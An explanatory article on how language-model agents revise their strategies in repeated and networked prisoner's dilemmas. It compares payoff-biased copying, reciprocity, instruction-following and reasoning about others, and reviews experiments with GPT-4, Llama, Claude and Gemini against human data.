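# How Language-Model Agents Revise Their Strategies in Repeated and Networked Social Dilemmas

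## What does it mean for a language-model agent to revise its strategy?

A language-model agent is a language model that receives a game's rules and history as text and writes a reply, which a program converts into a move. Since 2023, researchers have had such agents, sometimes in pairs and sometimes in the hundreds, play the games that economists, biologists and physicists use to study cooperation. Most of these games are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The agents change their moves over the course of a game. In some populations, cooperation drops early and then levels off, much as it does among people, but quite different ways of deciding can produce this same pattern.

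Evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how strategies spread through a population, has a standard explanation for such changes, which is that players copy, or offspring inherit, strategies that have earned high payoffs. *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory* counts this among the few simple assumptions on which the field rests, but notes that some theorists, based on behavioural experiments, think people imitate quite differently from players in the models. The assumption needs to be tested separately for language models because they learned from human writing, which contains both advice to return favours and textbook proofs that one should defect.

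### The prisoner's dilemma, in pairs and on a network

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns R, the reward. If both defect, each earns P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector earns T, the temptation, and the cooperator earns S, the sucker's payoff. Because T > R > P > S, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (Moyano and Sánchez, 2008) also mentions the customary condition 2R > T + S, which ensures that two players can't earn more by taking turns defecting than by always cooperating.

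| Own move | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 7 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 10 | P = 0 |

In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) paid 169 volunteers these amounts in euro cents. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same table. Theorists call this a weak prisoner's dilemma because P and S are both zero. Both moves earn nothing against a defector, so the only incentive to defect is the extra 3 for exploiting a cooperator. Grujić and colleagues chose these payoffs to make cooperation more likely.

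On a network, players interact only with those they are linked to, whereas in a well-mixed population they meet random partners each round. In *Coevolution of strategies and update rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma game* (2010), by Cardillo, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, each player occupies a node, makes the same move against all neighbours in a round and adds up the payoffs. On a square lattice, where each player has four neighbours, a cooperator can earn at most 28 in a round and a defector at most 40. Fixed links matter because cooperators can end up next to each other and earn 7 from every neighbour.

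### Fixed weights, changing text

Training adjusts a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how likely each reply is to a given text. Nobody trains the model during play, so the same prompt gives the same odds of cooperation in round 2 and in round 40, and any systematic change in an agent's behaviour must come from a change in its prompt. Single moves can also change by chance because the program usually samples a reply from the model's probabilities, so one switch from defection to cooperation is weak evidence that the agent has revised its strategy.

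The contents of the prompt limit what an agent can respond to. In Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' experiment, each round's message lists the round number and the last move and payoff of the agent and each of its neighbours. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), pairs of agents play ten rounds and see the full record of moves and payoffs. An agent can react in round 9 to a defection in round 3 if it sees the full record, but not if its prompt covers only the last round.

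Behaviour can change at three levels. At the level of the move, the history in the prompt changes and the model returns a different choice. This need not mean that its strategy has changed. A player who always repeats its partner's last move may switch moves constantly without ever revising its rule. That rule is a memory-one strategy, meaning that it depends only on both players' moves in the previous round. If the player did revise its rule, it would respond differently to the same recent events, for example by forgiving a defection early in the game and punishing it later. Many imitation models don't distinguish between these two kinds of change, because they define a strategy as either "cooperate" or "defect" and so count every change of move as a change of strategy.

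A strategy can be revised as text when the experimenter asks the model to write a plan and includes it in later prompts, where the same agent or another can rewrite it. Strategies can also change across the population when the experimenter replaces some agents, usually the low scorers, with new ones. Experiments with the donor game do this between generations. In that game, one player gives up resources and a randomly paired partner receives a multiple of them.

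Replacement and copying can produce the same rise in a strategy's share, but they require different abilities of the agents. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* explains that, in evolutionary models generally, biological selection needs no particular cognitive abilities, while imitation requires individuals to know which strategies are present and identify those with higher payoffs. If an experimenter deletes the low scorers and lets newcomers inherit something from the survivors, the population will tend to shift towards high-scoring strategies even if no agent sees another's score.

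### Four accounts of a changed move

Payoff-biased copying means adopting another player's behaviour because that player earned more. A language-model agent can do this only if its prompt contains other players' payoffs or enough information to work them out.

Conditional reciprocity means cooperating more when partners or neighbours have cooperated, regardless of what anyone earned. People on networks show a version of it called moody conditional cooperation, in which players respond to their neighbours' cooperation mainly after cooperating themselves. *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Cimini and Sánchez, 2014) argues from several experiments that people reciprocate the cooperation they observe and do not base their decisions on others' payoffs. The question is still open even for people, since *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts,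 2020) reports signs of copying in an experiment designed to look for it.

Instruction-following is behaviour that depends on the wording of the prompt (the goal, the role, the names of the moves) rather than on events in the game. Volunteers in a laboratory also read instructions, but a language model receives the instructions and the game in one stream of text, and its developers have usually trained it to follow instructions in such text.

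Reasoning about others means choosing a move by predicting what other players will do and how they will react. A reciprocator bases its move on what its neighbours did last time. A reasoner may also consider those events, but only as evidence about the next round.

More than one of these accounts can be true at once. A prompt that tells the agent to maximise its earnings may lead it to calculate how its neighbours will react, and the wording may make an agent more or less cooperative overall without changing how it responds to neighbours. To tell the accounts apart, an experimenter has to find out which changes to the prompt would change the agent's move.

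### The Fermi rule and the replicator equation

Payoff-biased copying comes with a mathematics of its own. Under the Fermi rule a player picks another player at random, on a network usually a neighbour, and copies that player with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (payoff of other − own payoff)))

β sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. At β = 0, the player copies with probability 1/2 regardless of payoffs. When β is large, the player almost always copies someone who earned more and almost never copies someone who earned less. The rule remains a default in simulation work. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (2026) applies it to 900 simulated agents with noise equivalent to β = 10, and *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) describes it as a commonly used model of how a population evolves.

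The replicator equation describes the population as a whole. If x is the share of cooperators, then

dx/dt = x (1 − x) (average payoff of cooperators − average payoff of defectors)

This is another way of writing that the cooperators' share grows in proportion to how far their payoff exceeds the population average.

Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, show how imitation leads to this equation. In their model, a player drawn at random from a large well-mixed population looks at a second random player and decides whether to copy it. The fraction of cooperators, x, can change only if one of the two cooperates and the other defects. The chance of drawing a defector who looks at a cooperator is x(1 − x), and the chance of the reverse is the same. The expected change in x is therefore x(1 − x) times the amount by which the probability that the defector copies the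 cooperator exceeds the probability that the cooperator copies the defector. If the probability of copying rises linearly with the payoff gap, this difference is proportional to the gap, and the replicator equation follows, up to a constant that sets the speed. Any finite population still fluctuates randomly, but the fluctuations shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of its size.

The Fermi rule is a curve and not a straight line. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, derived what it gives in a large population:

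dx/dt = x (1 − x) tanh(β/2 × payoff difference)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Near zero, tanh(z) is almost equal to z, so the dynamics approximate the replicator equation, apart from its speed, when β is small but not when it is larger. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) gives an elementary proof that the replicator equation holds when players copy only better earners, with a probability proportional to the gap in earnings, even if they compare earnings from a single game. A nonlinear rule such as Fermi's does not recover the equation exactly. In some cases this changes only the speed. With two strategies and a comparison of average payoffs, for example, tanh always has the same sign as the payoff difference, so the same strategy grows under both equations, but at different rates.

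With the payoffs in the table, a cooperator in a well-mixed population earns 7x per meeting on average and a defector earns 10x. The replicator equation becomes dx/dt = −3x²(1 − x), which is negative for every mixture, so cooperation dies out. Moyano and Sánchez also find that their well-mixed populations end in full defection. On a network, the same payoffs can favor cooperators instead.

### One defector and four neighbours

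In a hypothetical round on the lattice, a defector has two neighbours who cooperate and two who defect, so it earns 2 × 10 = 20. Anna, one of the cooperating neighbours, earns nothing from the defector but 3 × 7 = 21 from her three other neighbours, who all cooperate. The other cooperating neighbour earns 14, and the two defecting neighbours earn 10 each. What should the defector do in the next round?

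If the defector copies the best earner, it copies Anna and switches to cooperation. Under the Fermi rule, if it randomly draws Anna, the payoff gap is 1 and the chance of switching is about 0.52 at β = 0.1 and 0.73 at β = 1. Counting all four neighbours it might draw, the chance that it cooperates next round is about 0.22 at β = 0.1 and 0.18 at β = 1. The chance is lower at β = 1 because a more sensitive player almost never copies the cooperator who earned only 14. Proportional imitation, another rule that Cimini and Sánchez examine, divides the gap by the largest possible payoff difference, here 40, so the chance of switching is 0.025 if the defector draws Anna. "The agents copy success" is therefore a loose hypothesis without a specified copying rule.

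A player who follows conditional reciprocity considers only that two of four neighbours cooperated. Players differ in whether that is enough for them to cooperate, but Anna's 21 doesn't affect the decision.

A goal such as "maximise your payoff", read literally and with the neighbours' moves held fixed, implies defection, because an agent with two cooperating neighbours earns 20 by defecting and 14 by cooperating. Copying Anna is therefore an odd choice for the defector. She earned 21 with three cooperating neighbours, but the defector has only two and would earn 14 by copying her if no one else changed their move.

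For a player who reasons about others, the best choice depends on what it expects the two cooperators to do. If they will keep cooperating regardless, defection is best. If they will stop after one more defection but continue if the player cooperates too, defecting earns 20 once and nothing afterwards, while cooperating earns 14 every round and gives a higher total by the second round.

The totals 21 and 20 also appear as worked examples in the instructions that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues gave their agents, where a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns 21 and a defector with two earns 20. An agent could lean towards cooperation because these examples make it look slightly better, without copying anybody.

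### Why average cooperation cannot decide between them

A population could settle at 30 per cent cooperation in several ways. Every agent might cooperate at random with probability 0.3, or three in ten might always cooperate while the rest never do. Agents might also reciprocate. If each cooperates with probability 0.15 plus half the share of its neighbours who cooperated, the population also settles near 0.3.

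An experiment by Grujić and Lenaerts shows that comparing only cooperation levels can miss differences in how people make decisions. They had 144 people play for 50 rounds on small lattices. Everyone saw their neighbours' moves, but only one group also saw their neighbours' earnings. In both groups, cooperation began at about half and fell to around 30 per cent within about ten rounds, and the distributions of individual cooperation did not differ significantly. But people who could see earnings tended to imitate more successful neighbours, and this tendency grew with the payoff gap.

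Language models pose the same difficulty. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried nine models and kept the one whose average cooperation was closest to the human figure, but its agents still responded to their neighbours differently from people.

Counting moves that look like copying does not help much either, because when players have only two moves to choose from, many moves will match a neighbour's by chance. In the experiment of Grujić and colleagues, more than 70 per cent of moves were consistent with imitating the best-earning neighbour. But when the researchers shuffled the players' positions on the lattice a thousand times, keeping each player's sequence of moves, they found about as much apparent imitation.

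### Changes that would separate the accounts

The better method is to change one thing that players know and observe their next move. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* recommends this for human subjects, to distinguish imitation from rules that have players judge only their own results. The method is easier to use with language-model agents because they know the game's history only from the prompt. An experimenter can invent a history and give it to the model hundreds of times with a single detail changed. For the defector with four neighbours, the accounts imply roughly the following.

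| Change in the prompt | Payoff-biased copying | Conditional reciprocity | Instruction-following | Reasoning about others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's payoff drops from 21 to 14; all moves stay the same | Less cooperation | No change | No change | Perhaps a change, through the forecast of Anna's next move |
| A defecting neighbour becomes a cooperator; all payoffs stay the same | Little change, as that neighbour earned only 10 | More cooperation | No change | Depends on the forecast |
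| The goal becomes "maximise the group's total" | No change | No change | More cooperation | More cooperation, as the aim of the calculation is different |
| The prompt announces the last round | No change | No change | No change | Defection, as nobody can react any more |
| The neighbours become "computer programs" instead of "humans" | No change | No change | A change, if the label itself triggers a norm | A change, if programs seem likely to react differently |

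Some of these tests are hard to run cleanly. Anna's payoff of 21 means that all her other neighbours cooperated, which is a reason to expect her to go on cooperating. A model that responds to her payoff could therefore be predicting her next move rather than copying her. It is also hard to change moves while holding payoffs fixed, because a cooperator's total is always a multiple of 7 and a defector's a multiple of 10, and with four neighbours the only total they share is zero. Changing a defector who earned 10 into a cooperator who earned 10 would show the model a result that is impossible under the rules, and a capable model might notice. An experimenter could avoid this by adding a random bonus, drawn separately for each player, to the displayed earnings and explaining it in the prompt. A total of 14 could then belong to a defector who earned 10 and drew a bonus of 4, or to a cooperator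 who earned 7 and drew a bonus of 7.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* applies a further test to pairs of agents by rescaling all the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by ten does not change their order, so neither a reciprocator nor a literal maximiser has a reason to change. Under the Fermi rule, it has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so the defector's chance of copying Anna would rise from 0.52 to 0.73. Under proportional imitation, the chance would stay at 0.025.

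The length of the game and the description of the partners bear most directly on reasoning about others. Grujić and colleagues drew the number of rounds at random between 40 and 60 so that their volunteers could not know when the game would end. With a language model, an experimenter can state or withhold the number of rounds in the prompt. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues told their agents that the neighbours were human, although they were other copies of the model, and report that this framing substantially affected behaviour. The word "human" may have led the agents to follow a norm of fair dealing or to predict how people respond, and this result alone does not distinguish between the two. To separate them, an experimenter would have to vary the label and the expected conduct independently, for instance by describing a human who always defects and a program that repeats the agent's last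 move.

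## How do agents respond to a single partner in a repeated game?

Reciprocity is easier to recognise in pairs than on a network because an agent with a single partner responds to only one other player's moves. An observer can identify it from what the agent does after each of the four possible outcomes of a round.

### Strategies as four probabilities

A memory-one strategy consists of a first move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round (CC, CD, DC and DD). C stands for cooperate and D for defect, and the agent's move is written first, so CD means that the agent cooperated and its partner defected.

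| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger (memory-one version) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat starts with cooperation and then repeats the partner's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats the agent's own move if it earned R or T and otherwise switches. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) defines grim trigger as cooperating until the opponent defects and then defecting for the rest of the game. This takes more than one round of memory, because a defection in round 3 still counts in round 50. The version in the table produces the same moves only if the agent never makes a move by accident. If it cooperates by accident after it has started defecting, and its partner also cooperates,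 the outcome is CC and it keeps cooperating, whereas a true grim trigger would go back to defecting.

Payoff-biased copying gives the same four cooperation probabilities as grim trigger. After CD, the partner has earned more, so the player switches to defection. After DC, the player has earned more and keeps defecting. After CC or DD, both made the same move, so copying changes nothing. An agent that stops cooperating for good after one defection could therefore be copying the higher earner or practicing unforgiving reciprocity. Tit-for-tat is easier to tell from copying because it returns to cooperation after DC, which means adopting the move of a partner who earned less.

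Suppose a partner defects in rounds 3 and 4 and cooperates in all others.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | C | D | D | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | D | C | C | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | C |

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger first differ in round 6, after the partner has returned to cooperation. If the partner had kept defecting, the two strategies would have produced the same moves until the end of the game.

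### Inferring a strategy from moves

The simplest way to estimate how often an agent cooperates after each outcome is to count. If an agent cooperated after 3 of 12 rounds that ended in DC, the estimate for DC is 0.25. But a ten-round game provides only nine observations across all four outcomes, and if both players always cooperate, there are none for CD, DC or DD. *SODE* (2026), a framework for analysing the social behaviour of language-model agents, includes a measure that subtracts the cooperation rate after CD from the rate after CC. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift all score 1 on it, so it detects retaliation but not whether the agent later forgives.

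Researchers also compare an agent's moves with a list of known rules. Over ten rounds, several rules often prescribe the same moves, so *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) treats its matches only as resemblances. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* uses classifiers trained on simulated games between players who followed tit-for-tat, win-stay, lose-shift, always cooperate or always defect, some with 5 per cent random errors. It applies a classifier to the language models' games and bases its main analysis on labels with a probability above 0.9. Because grim trigger is not among the four rules, a classifier could confidently label an agent tit-for-tat when it is playing grim trigger against a partner who never returns to cooperation.

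Economists often use the strategy frequency estimation method. They assume that players follow rules from a list, with occasional errors, and find the mix of rules that makes the observed moves most likely. Suppose an agent plays C C C D D D C C against the partner in the table. It departs from tit-for-tat once, in round 6, and from grim trigger twice, in rounds 7 and 8. With an error rate of 5 per cent, tit-for-tat would produce this sequence with probability 0.05 × 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.035 and grim trigger with probability 0.05² × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.0018, so tit-for-tat is 19 times as likely to produce it. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), which applies the method to people playing against an AI, uses only six strategies because a longer list risks overfitting when histories are short.

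### GPT-4 and a single defection

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) report early experiments, first released as a preprint in 2023. GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, played 1,224 ten-round games against each other and against themselves. The games were two-player games with two moves each, drawn from six families, and included 63 from the prisoner's dilemma family. The researchers scored each model by dividing its points by the most it could have earned if both players had played in its favour. GPT-4 scored highest overall, with 0.854, and scored 0.871 in the prisoner's dilemma family. Because this score counts only a player's own points, a high score in a prisoner's dilemma does not show that the player cooperated.

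They then examined one prisoner's dilemma closely, with R = 8, S = 0, T = 10 and P = 5, and added three scripted partners. One always defected, one always cooperated, and one defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. Akata and colleagues report these shares of rounds in which each model defected:

| Model | Partner always defects | Partner always cooperates | Partner defects once | Partner is a copy |
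|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| text-davinci-003 | 40% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 but, after its partner's single defection, defected in all nine remaining rounds. Tit-for-tat would have cooperated again in round 3. GPT-4's moves against the three scripted partners fit a cooperation probability of 1 after a round in which both players cooperated and 0 after any other outcome.

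Because this partner never retaliated, GPT-4's refusal to forgive earned it 90 points, where tit-for-tat would have earned 74. But GPT-4 was not simply maximising its points, and its behaviour looks more like retaliation than planning. It cooperated for ten rounds with the partner that always cooperated, earning 80 points when it could have had 100. It did not defect in the last round, although the prompt gave the number of rounds. In further tests, it also did not respond to changes in the probability that the game would continue.

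Akata and colleagues varied the order and names of the options, the payoff unit, the cover story and the length of the game, and concluded that the prompt did not cause GPT-4's reluctance to forgive. When they combined different labels and units, joint cooperation with the partner that defected once was at most 10 per cent in all but two combinations, both of which used coins as the unit.

Two pieces of information about the partner did change GPT-4's moves. When told in the prompt that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round. When told that the other player could make mistakes, it started cooperating again after a defection. The payoff table was the same in both cases, so payoff-biased copying would not predict either change. Expectations about the partner could explain both, although the remark about mistakes may also have been a hint to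 forgive.

### Predicting a partner's move without using the prediction

The Battle of the Sexes is a coordination game in which both players earn nothing unless they choose the same option. The first option pays one player 10 and the other 7, and the second option reverses these payoffs. People often coordinate by taking turns, so Akata and colleagues included a scripted partner that alternated between the options.

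GPT-4 chose its preferred option in all ten rounds and therefore coordinated in only five. It earned 50 points, while perfect turn-taking would have earned it 85. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4's stubbornness could look like self-interest, but here it lowered its own score.

The researchers tested whether GPT-4 had failed to recognise the pattern by asking it, as a player, to predict the partner's next move. Its predictions matched the alternation from round 5. When they showed it the same game as one between two other players, it predicted correctly from round 3. GPT-4 could therefore predict the partner's moves, but it did not act on such a prediction when asked only for a move.

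A third version of the prompt, called social chain-of-thought, asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, so the written prediction became part of the text on which it based its choice. With this prompt, GPT-4 alternated from round 5 and coordinated in eight of the ten rounds. Reasoning about the other player can thus change an agent's moves, but GPT-4 did not reliably do this unless asked.

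In an experiment with 195 people, a version of GPT-4 that predicted its partner's move before choosing its own coordinated with people more often in the Battle of the Sexes than ordinary GPT-4 did, and the people earned more. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly, and people's average scores did not differ significantly. A correct prediction helps less in that game because defecting earns more in the current round whatever the partner does.

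### Random partners over 100 rounds

Ten rounds may be too few to see how an agent settles into a strategy. Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play games of 100 rounds and repeated each game 100 times. In each game, the partner cooperated at random with a fixed probability, which ranged from 0 to 1 across games. Because such a partner never reacts, an agent earns the most by always defecting. The researchers prompted the models to earn as many points as possible in the long run, but all three still cooperated more when the partner cooperated more often.

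Llama 2 hardly ever cooperated with partners that cooperated up to 40 per cent of the time. Above that level, its cooperation rose quickly with the partner's, most steeply for partners that cooperated 60 to 70 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20 to 40 per cent of rounds even with partners that defected most of the time, but it did not cooperate in every round with a partner that always cooperated. Llama 3 cooperated in less than 30 per cent of rounds with any partner that sometimes defected, but in nearly 100 per cent with one that never did.

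Grim trigger would produce a jump like Llama 3's. A partner that cooperates 90 per cent of the time first defects in round 10 on average, so grim trigger would cooperate in only about 10 of the 100 rounds. The strategy frequency estimates also favour grim trigger for Llama 3 throughout. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, the estimates shift from grim trigger to always cooperate once the partner cooperates more than about 60 per cent of the time.

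But a true grim trigger needs the whole history, and these prompts listed only the last ten rounds. When the partner cooperated 90 per cent of the time, about a third of these lists would contain no defection by the partner (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If Llama 3 still defected in those cases, it must have been responding to its own earlier defections or to the running point totals, which were also in the prompt.

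The researchers showed the models only the last ten rounds because of how Llama 2 behaved when given the full history. Against a partner that always defected, it stopped cooperating after about 5 to 10 rounds, then gradually resumed and was cooperating fully after round 50. When shown only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. An experiment lasting only ten rounds would have missed the return to cooperation after the initial retaliation. The other two models behaved much the same with either history. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), which studies a DeepSeek reasoning model, also limits the history to ten rounds, so a partner's early defection drops out of that model's prompt as well.

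### Newer models

All seven models in these two studies predate mid-2024. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026, on 38 games. His prompts stated the number of rounds and gave the full history, and he randomised the names of the options. For ten games that involve cooperation, most of them prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, he calculated how often each model cooperated after its partner cooperated, and how often it did so after its partner defected.

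| Model | Cooperation after partner cooperated | Cooperation after partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The first five models clearly reciprocate, while GPT-5 Nano defects almost regardless of its partner. Llama 3.3 cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation, which fits no standard strategy. All these models had the same prompts, so whether an agent reciprocates depends on which model it uses.

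Affonso describes the Claude models as close to tit-for-tat and the Gemini 3 models as closer to grim trigger because the Gemini models forgave less often, but his figures do not support this distinction. Tit-for-tat never cooperates immediately after a partner's defection, so Gemini 3 Flash, which did so 0.3 per cent of the time, is closer to it on this measure than Claude Opus 4.6. The two strategies differ only after rounds in which the player defected and its partner cooperated, and the table's first column combines those rounds with rounds of mutual cooperation. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, also sorts moves by the co-player's previous action alone.

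The models differed more clearly in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54 per cent of cases in each of the first nine rounds but never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 per cent of cases in round 10. Some of Claude's scripted partners always defected, so a strict reciprocator would have cooperated in well under 100 per cent of cases by then even in a game with no known end. Gemini's defection in the last round also lowers its figure in the table, because an agent that always returned cooperation except in the last of ten rounds would score only about 89 per cent.

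The announced end of the game can explain Gemini 3 Pro's sudden drop, but simple reciprocity cannot. The model may have worked out that nobody could punish it after round 10, or it may have learned from textbooks that players defect in the last round. Written rationales like those that *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) collects in evolutionary tournaments might help distinguish these two possibilities.

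Small differences in Affonso's table deserve little weight because nine of the more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played each scripted partner only once per game. Affonso also reports 54,560 trials for one part of the experiment and about 3,300 for the other, but a total of only 51,906. These problems can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 92.8 and 2.1 per cent.

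### Do these responses carry over to copies?

Most populations of language-model agents consist of copies of one model. How these copies treat each other depends partly on which outcomes they reach, so the reciprocity a model shows toward scripted partners may not appear among its copies. In the experiment by Akata and colleagues, neither GPT-4 nor Llama 2 ever defected against its own copy, so the two models look identical in these games. Against scripted partners, Llama 2 cooperated unconditionally, even with a partner that always defected, while GPT-4 stopped cooperating after one defection. Two copies of GPT-4 never showed this response because neither defected first.

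When two copies of the same agent play each other, accidental defections can greatly affect how often they cooperate. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting until another accident occurs. After such an accident, two grim-trigger players never cooperate with each other again. Two players who follow win-stay, lose-shift both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. All three strategies retaliate against a defector, yet with rare errors their long-run rates of cooperation are about 50 per cent for tit-for-tat, close to zero for grim trigger and close to 100 per cent for win-stay, lose-shift.

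Affonso's rates for Claude Opus 4.6 are consistent with a similar range of outcomes when two copies play each other. Suppose each copy cooperates with probability 0.928 whenever its partner has just cooperated and 0.045 whenever its partner has just defected. If both cooperate with probability x in one round, they cooperate with probability 0.045 + 0.883x in the next. Starting from full cooperation, the rate falls to about 59 per cent by round 10 and eventually to about 38 per cent. But the 92.8 per cent could also be an average of perfect cooperation after mutual cooperation and frequent refusals after rounds in which only the partner cooperated. In that case, two copies that start by cooperating would never stop. Affonso had 16 mostly cheaper models play against themselves, but tested the nine more capable models only against scripted partners.

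A direct test would have the same model play both kinds of partner. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes such a design, in which a model plays ten-round games against four fixed strategies and against an identically configured copy, with 30 simulations per condition. If the program cannot read a model's reply after one retry, it records a defection. This would not change the moves of a partner that always defects, but a single unreadable reply could end cooperation for the rest of the game between two copies that keep defecting after any defection.

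## How do agents on a network respond to their neighbours?

An agent on a network makes the same move against all its neighbours, so it cannot punish a defector without also defecting against those that cooperated. Tit-for-tat has no exact equivalent, because an agent with two cooperating and two defecting neighbours has to decide how many cooperators are enough for it to cooperate too.

Two teams have studied how language-model agents respond to their neighbours by repeating experiments first run with people. The two human experiments had conflicting results on whether a network helps cooperation, so each team's results need to be compared with the human experiment it repeated.

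### People on a ring

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, placed volunteers on a ring, each with k neighbours, half on each side. Cooperating cost c = 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour b points, with b/c set to 2, 4 or 6. Defecting cost nothing and gave nothing. After each round the volunteers saw their neighbours' moves, their own total and each neighbour's total.

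A model in which players copy successful neighbours predicts that cooperation succeeds on such a network when b/c > k. For k = 2, we can see why by looking at the edge between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors. Suppose that b = 60, so that cooperating costs 20 in total.

| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator inside the block | 2 | 100 |
| Cooperator at the edge | 1 | 40 |
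| Defector at the edge | 1 | 60 |
| Defector inside the block | 0 | 0 |

One player at a time now copies the move of one of its two neighbours, favouring the higher earner. The defector at the edge chooses between a cooperator who earned 40 and a defector who earned nothing, so it will probably cooperate. The cooperator at the edge chooses between a cooperator who earned 100 and a defector who earned 60, so it will probably keep cooperating, and the block of cooperators tends to grow. For other values of b, the higher earner is the cooperator in the first case if b − 2c > 0 and in the second if 2b − 2c > b. Both conditions reduce to b/c > k, since k = 2 here.

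The rule b/c > k holds here only because the player compares its neighbours with each other. Under the Fermi rule, a player compares a neighbour's earnings with its own. At the edge between cooperators and defectors, the defector always earns 2c more than the cooperator next to it, however large b is, so defection would spread. A population could therefore copy high earners and still not follow b/c > k.

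Rand and colleagues had 109 Yale students play 50 rounds in groups of about eight, each with two neighbours on a ring (k = 2) and a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 6. Cooperation stayed high when players kept their positions but declined when the experimenters reshuffled them every round. The researchers also recruited 1,163 people online for 15-round games covering nine combinations of k and b/c. Cooperation kept falling unless b/c exceeded k. When it did, cooperation levelled off, cooperators ended up next to one another, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

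The prediction assumes copying, but Rand and colleagues point out that people could have reached the same threshold without it. When b/c > k, a single cooperating neighbour covers the whole cost of cooperating. In the example, one neighbour brings in 60 points and cooperating costs 20. A person who cooperates as long as it doesn't lose them money would follow the rule without looking at what others earned.

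Cooperators whose neighbours had all cooperated switched to defection 14.1 per cent of the time when b/c was at most k, but only 5.1 per cent of the time when it was larger. Copying and simple reciprocity do not easily explain this difference, because these people had no defecting neighbours to copy or retaliate against. They seem to have responded to the incentives directly, or to what they expected their neighbours to do under those incentives.

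### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same ring

In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, Han, Battu and colleagues (2025) repeated both experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used 8 agents for the long games and 25 for the short ones, kept the other parameters the same, and ran each experiment five times.

*Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, a preprint by Han, Battu and colleagues (2024), includes a sample dialogue in which the model is first asked to pretend to be a human in a laboratory and then given instructions that follow those Rand and colleagues gave their volunteers. After each round the agent reads every neighbour's move and total, so it has the information it needs for payoff-biased copying. It also reads how many of a neighbour's points came from the agent itself and how many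 came from others. On a ring with k = 2, an agent could work out from this what the player beyond its neighbour had done.

In their dialogue, Han and colleagues tell the agent both to emulate a person and to aim for as many points as it can, although they write that they chose emulation instead of asking it to maximise profit. They also tell it that the game will last about 15 rounds, whereas Rand and colleagues kept the length of their 15-round games secret to avoid defection near the end.

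GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time in all nine combinations of k and b/c. In the longer games it also settled into a two-round cycle, which people never showed. The cycle appears in the average only if many agents switch moves at the same time. They could do this without reacting to one another if they started with the same move and then simply alternated.

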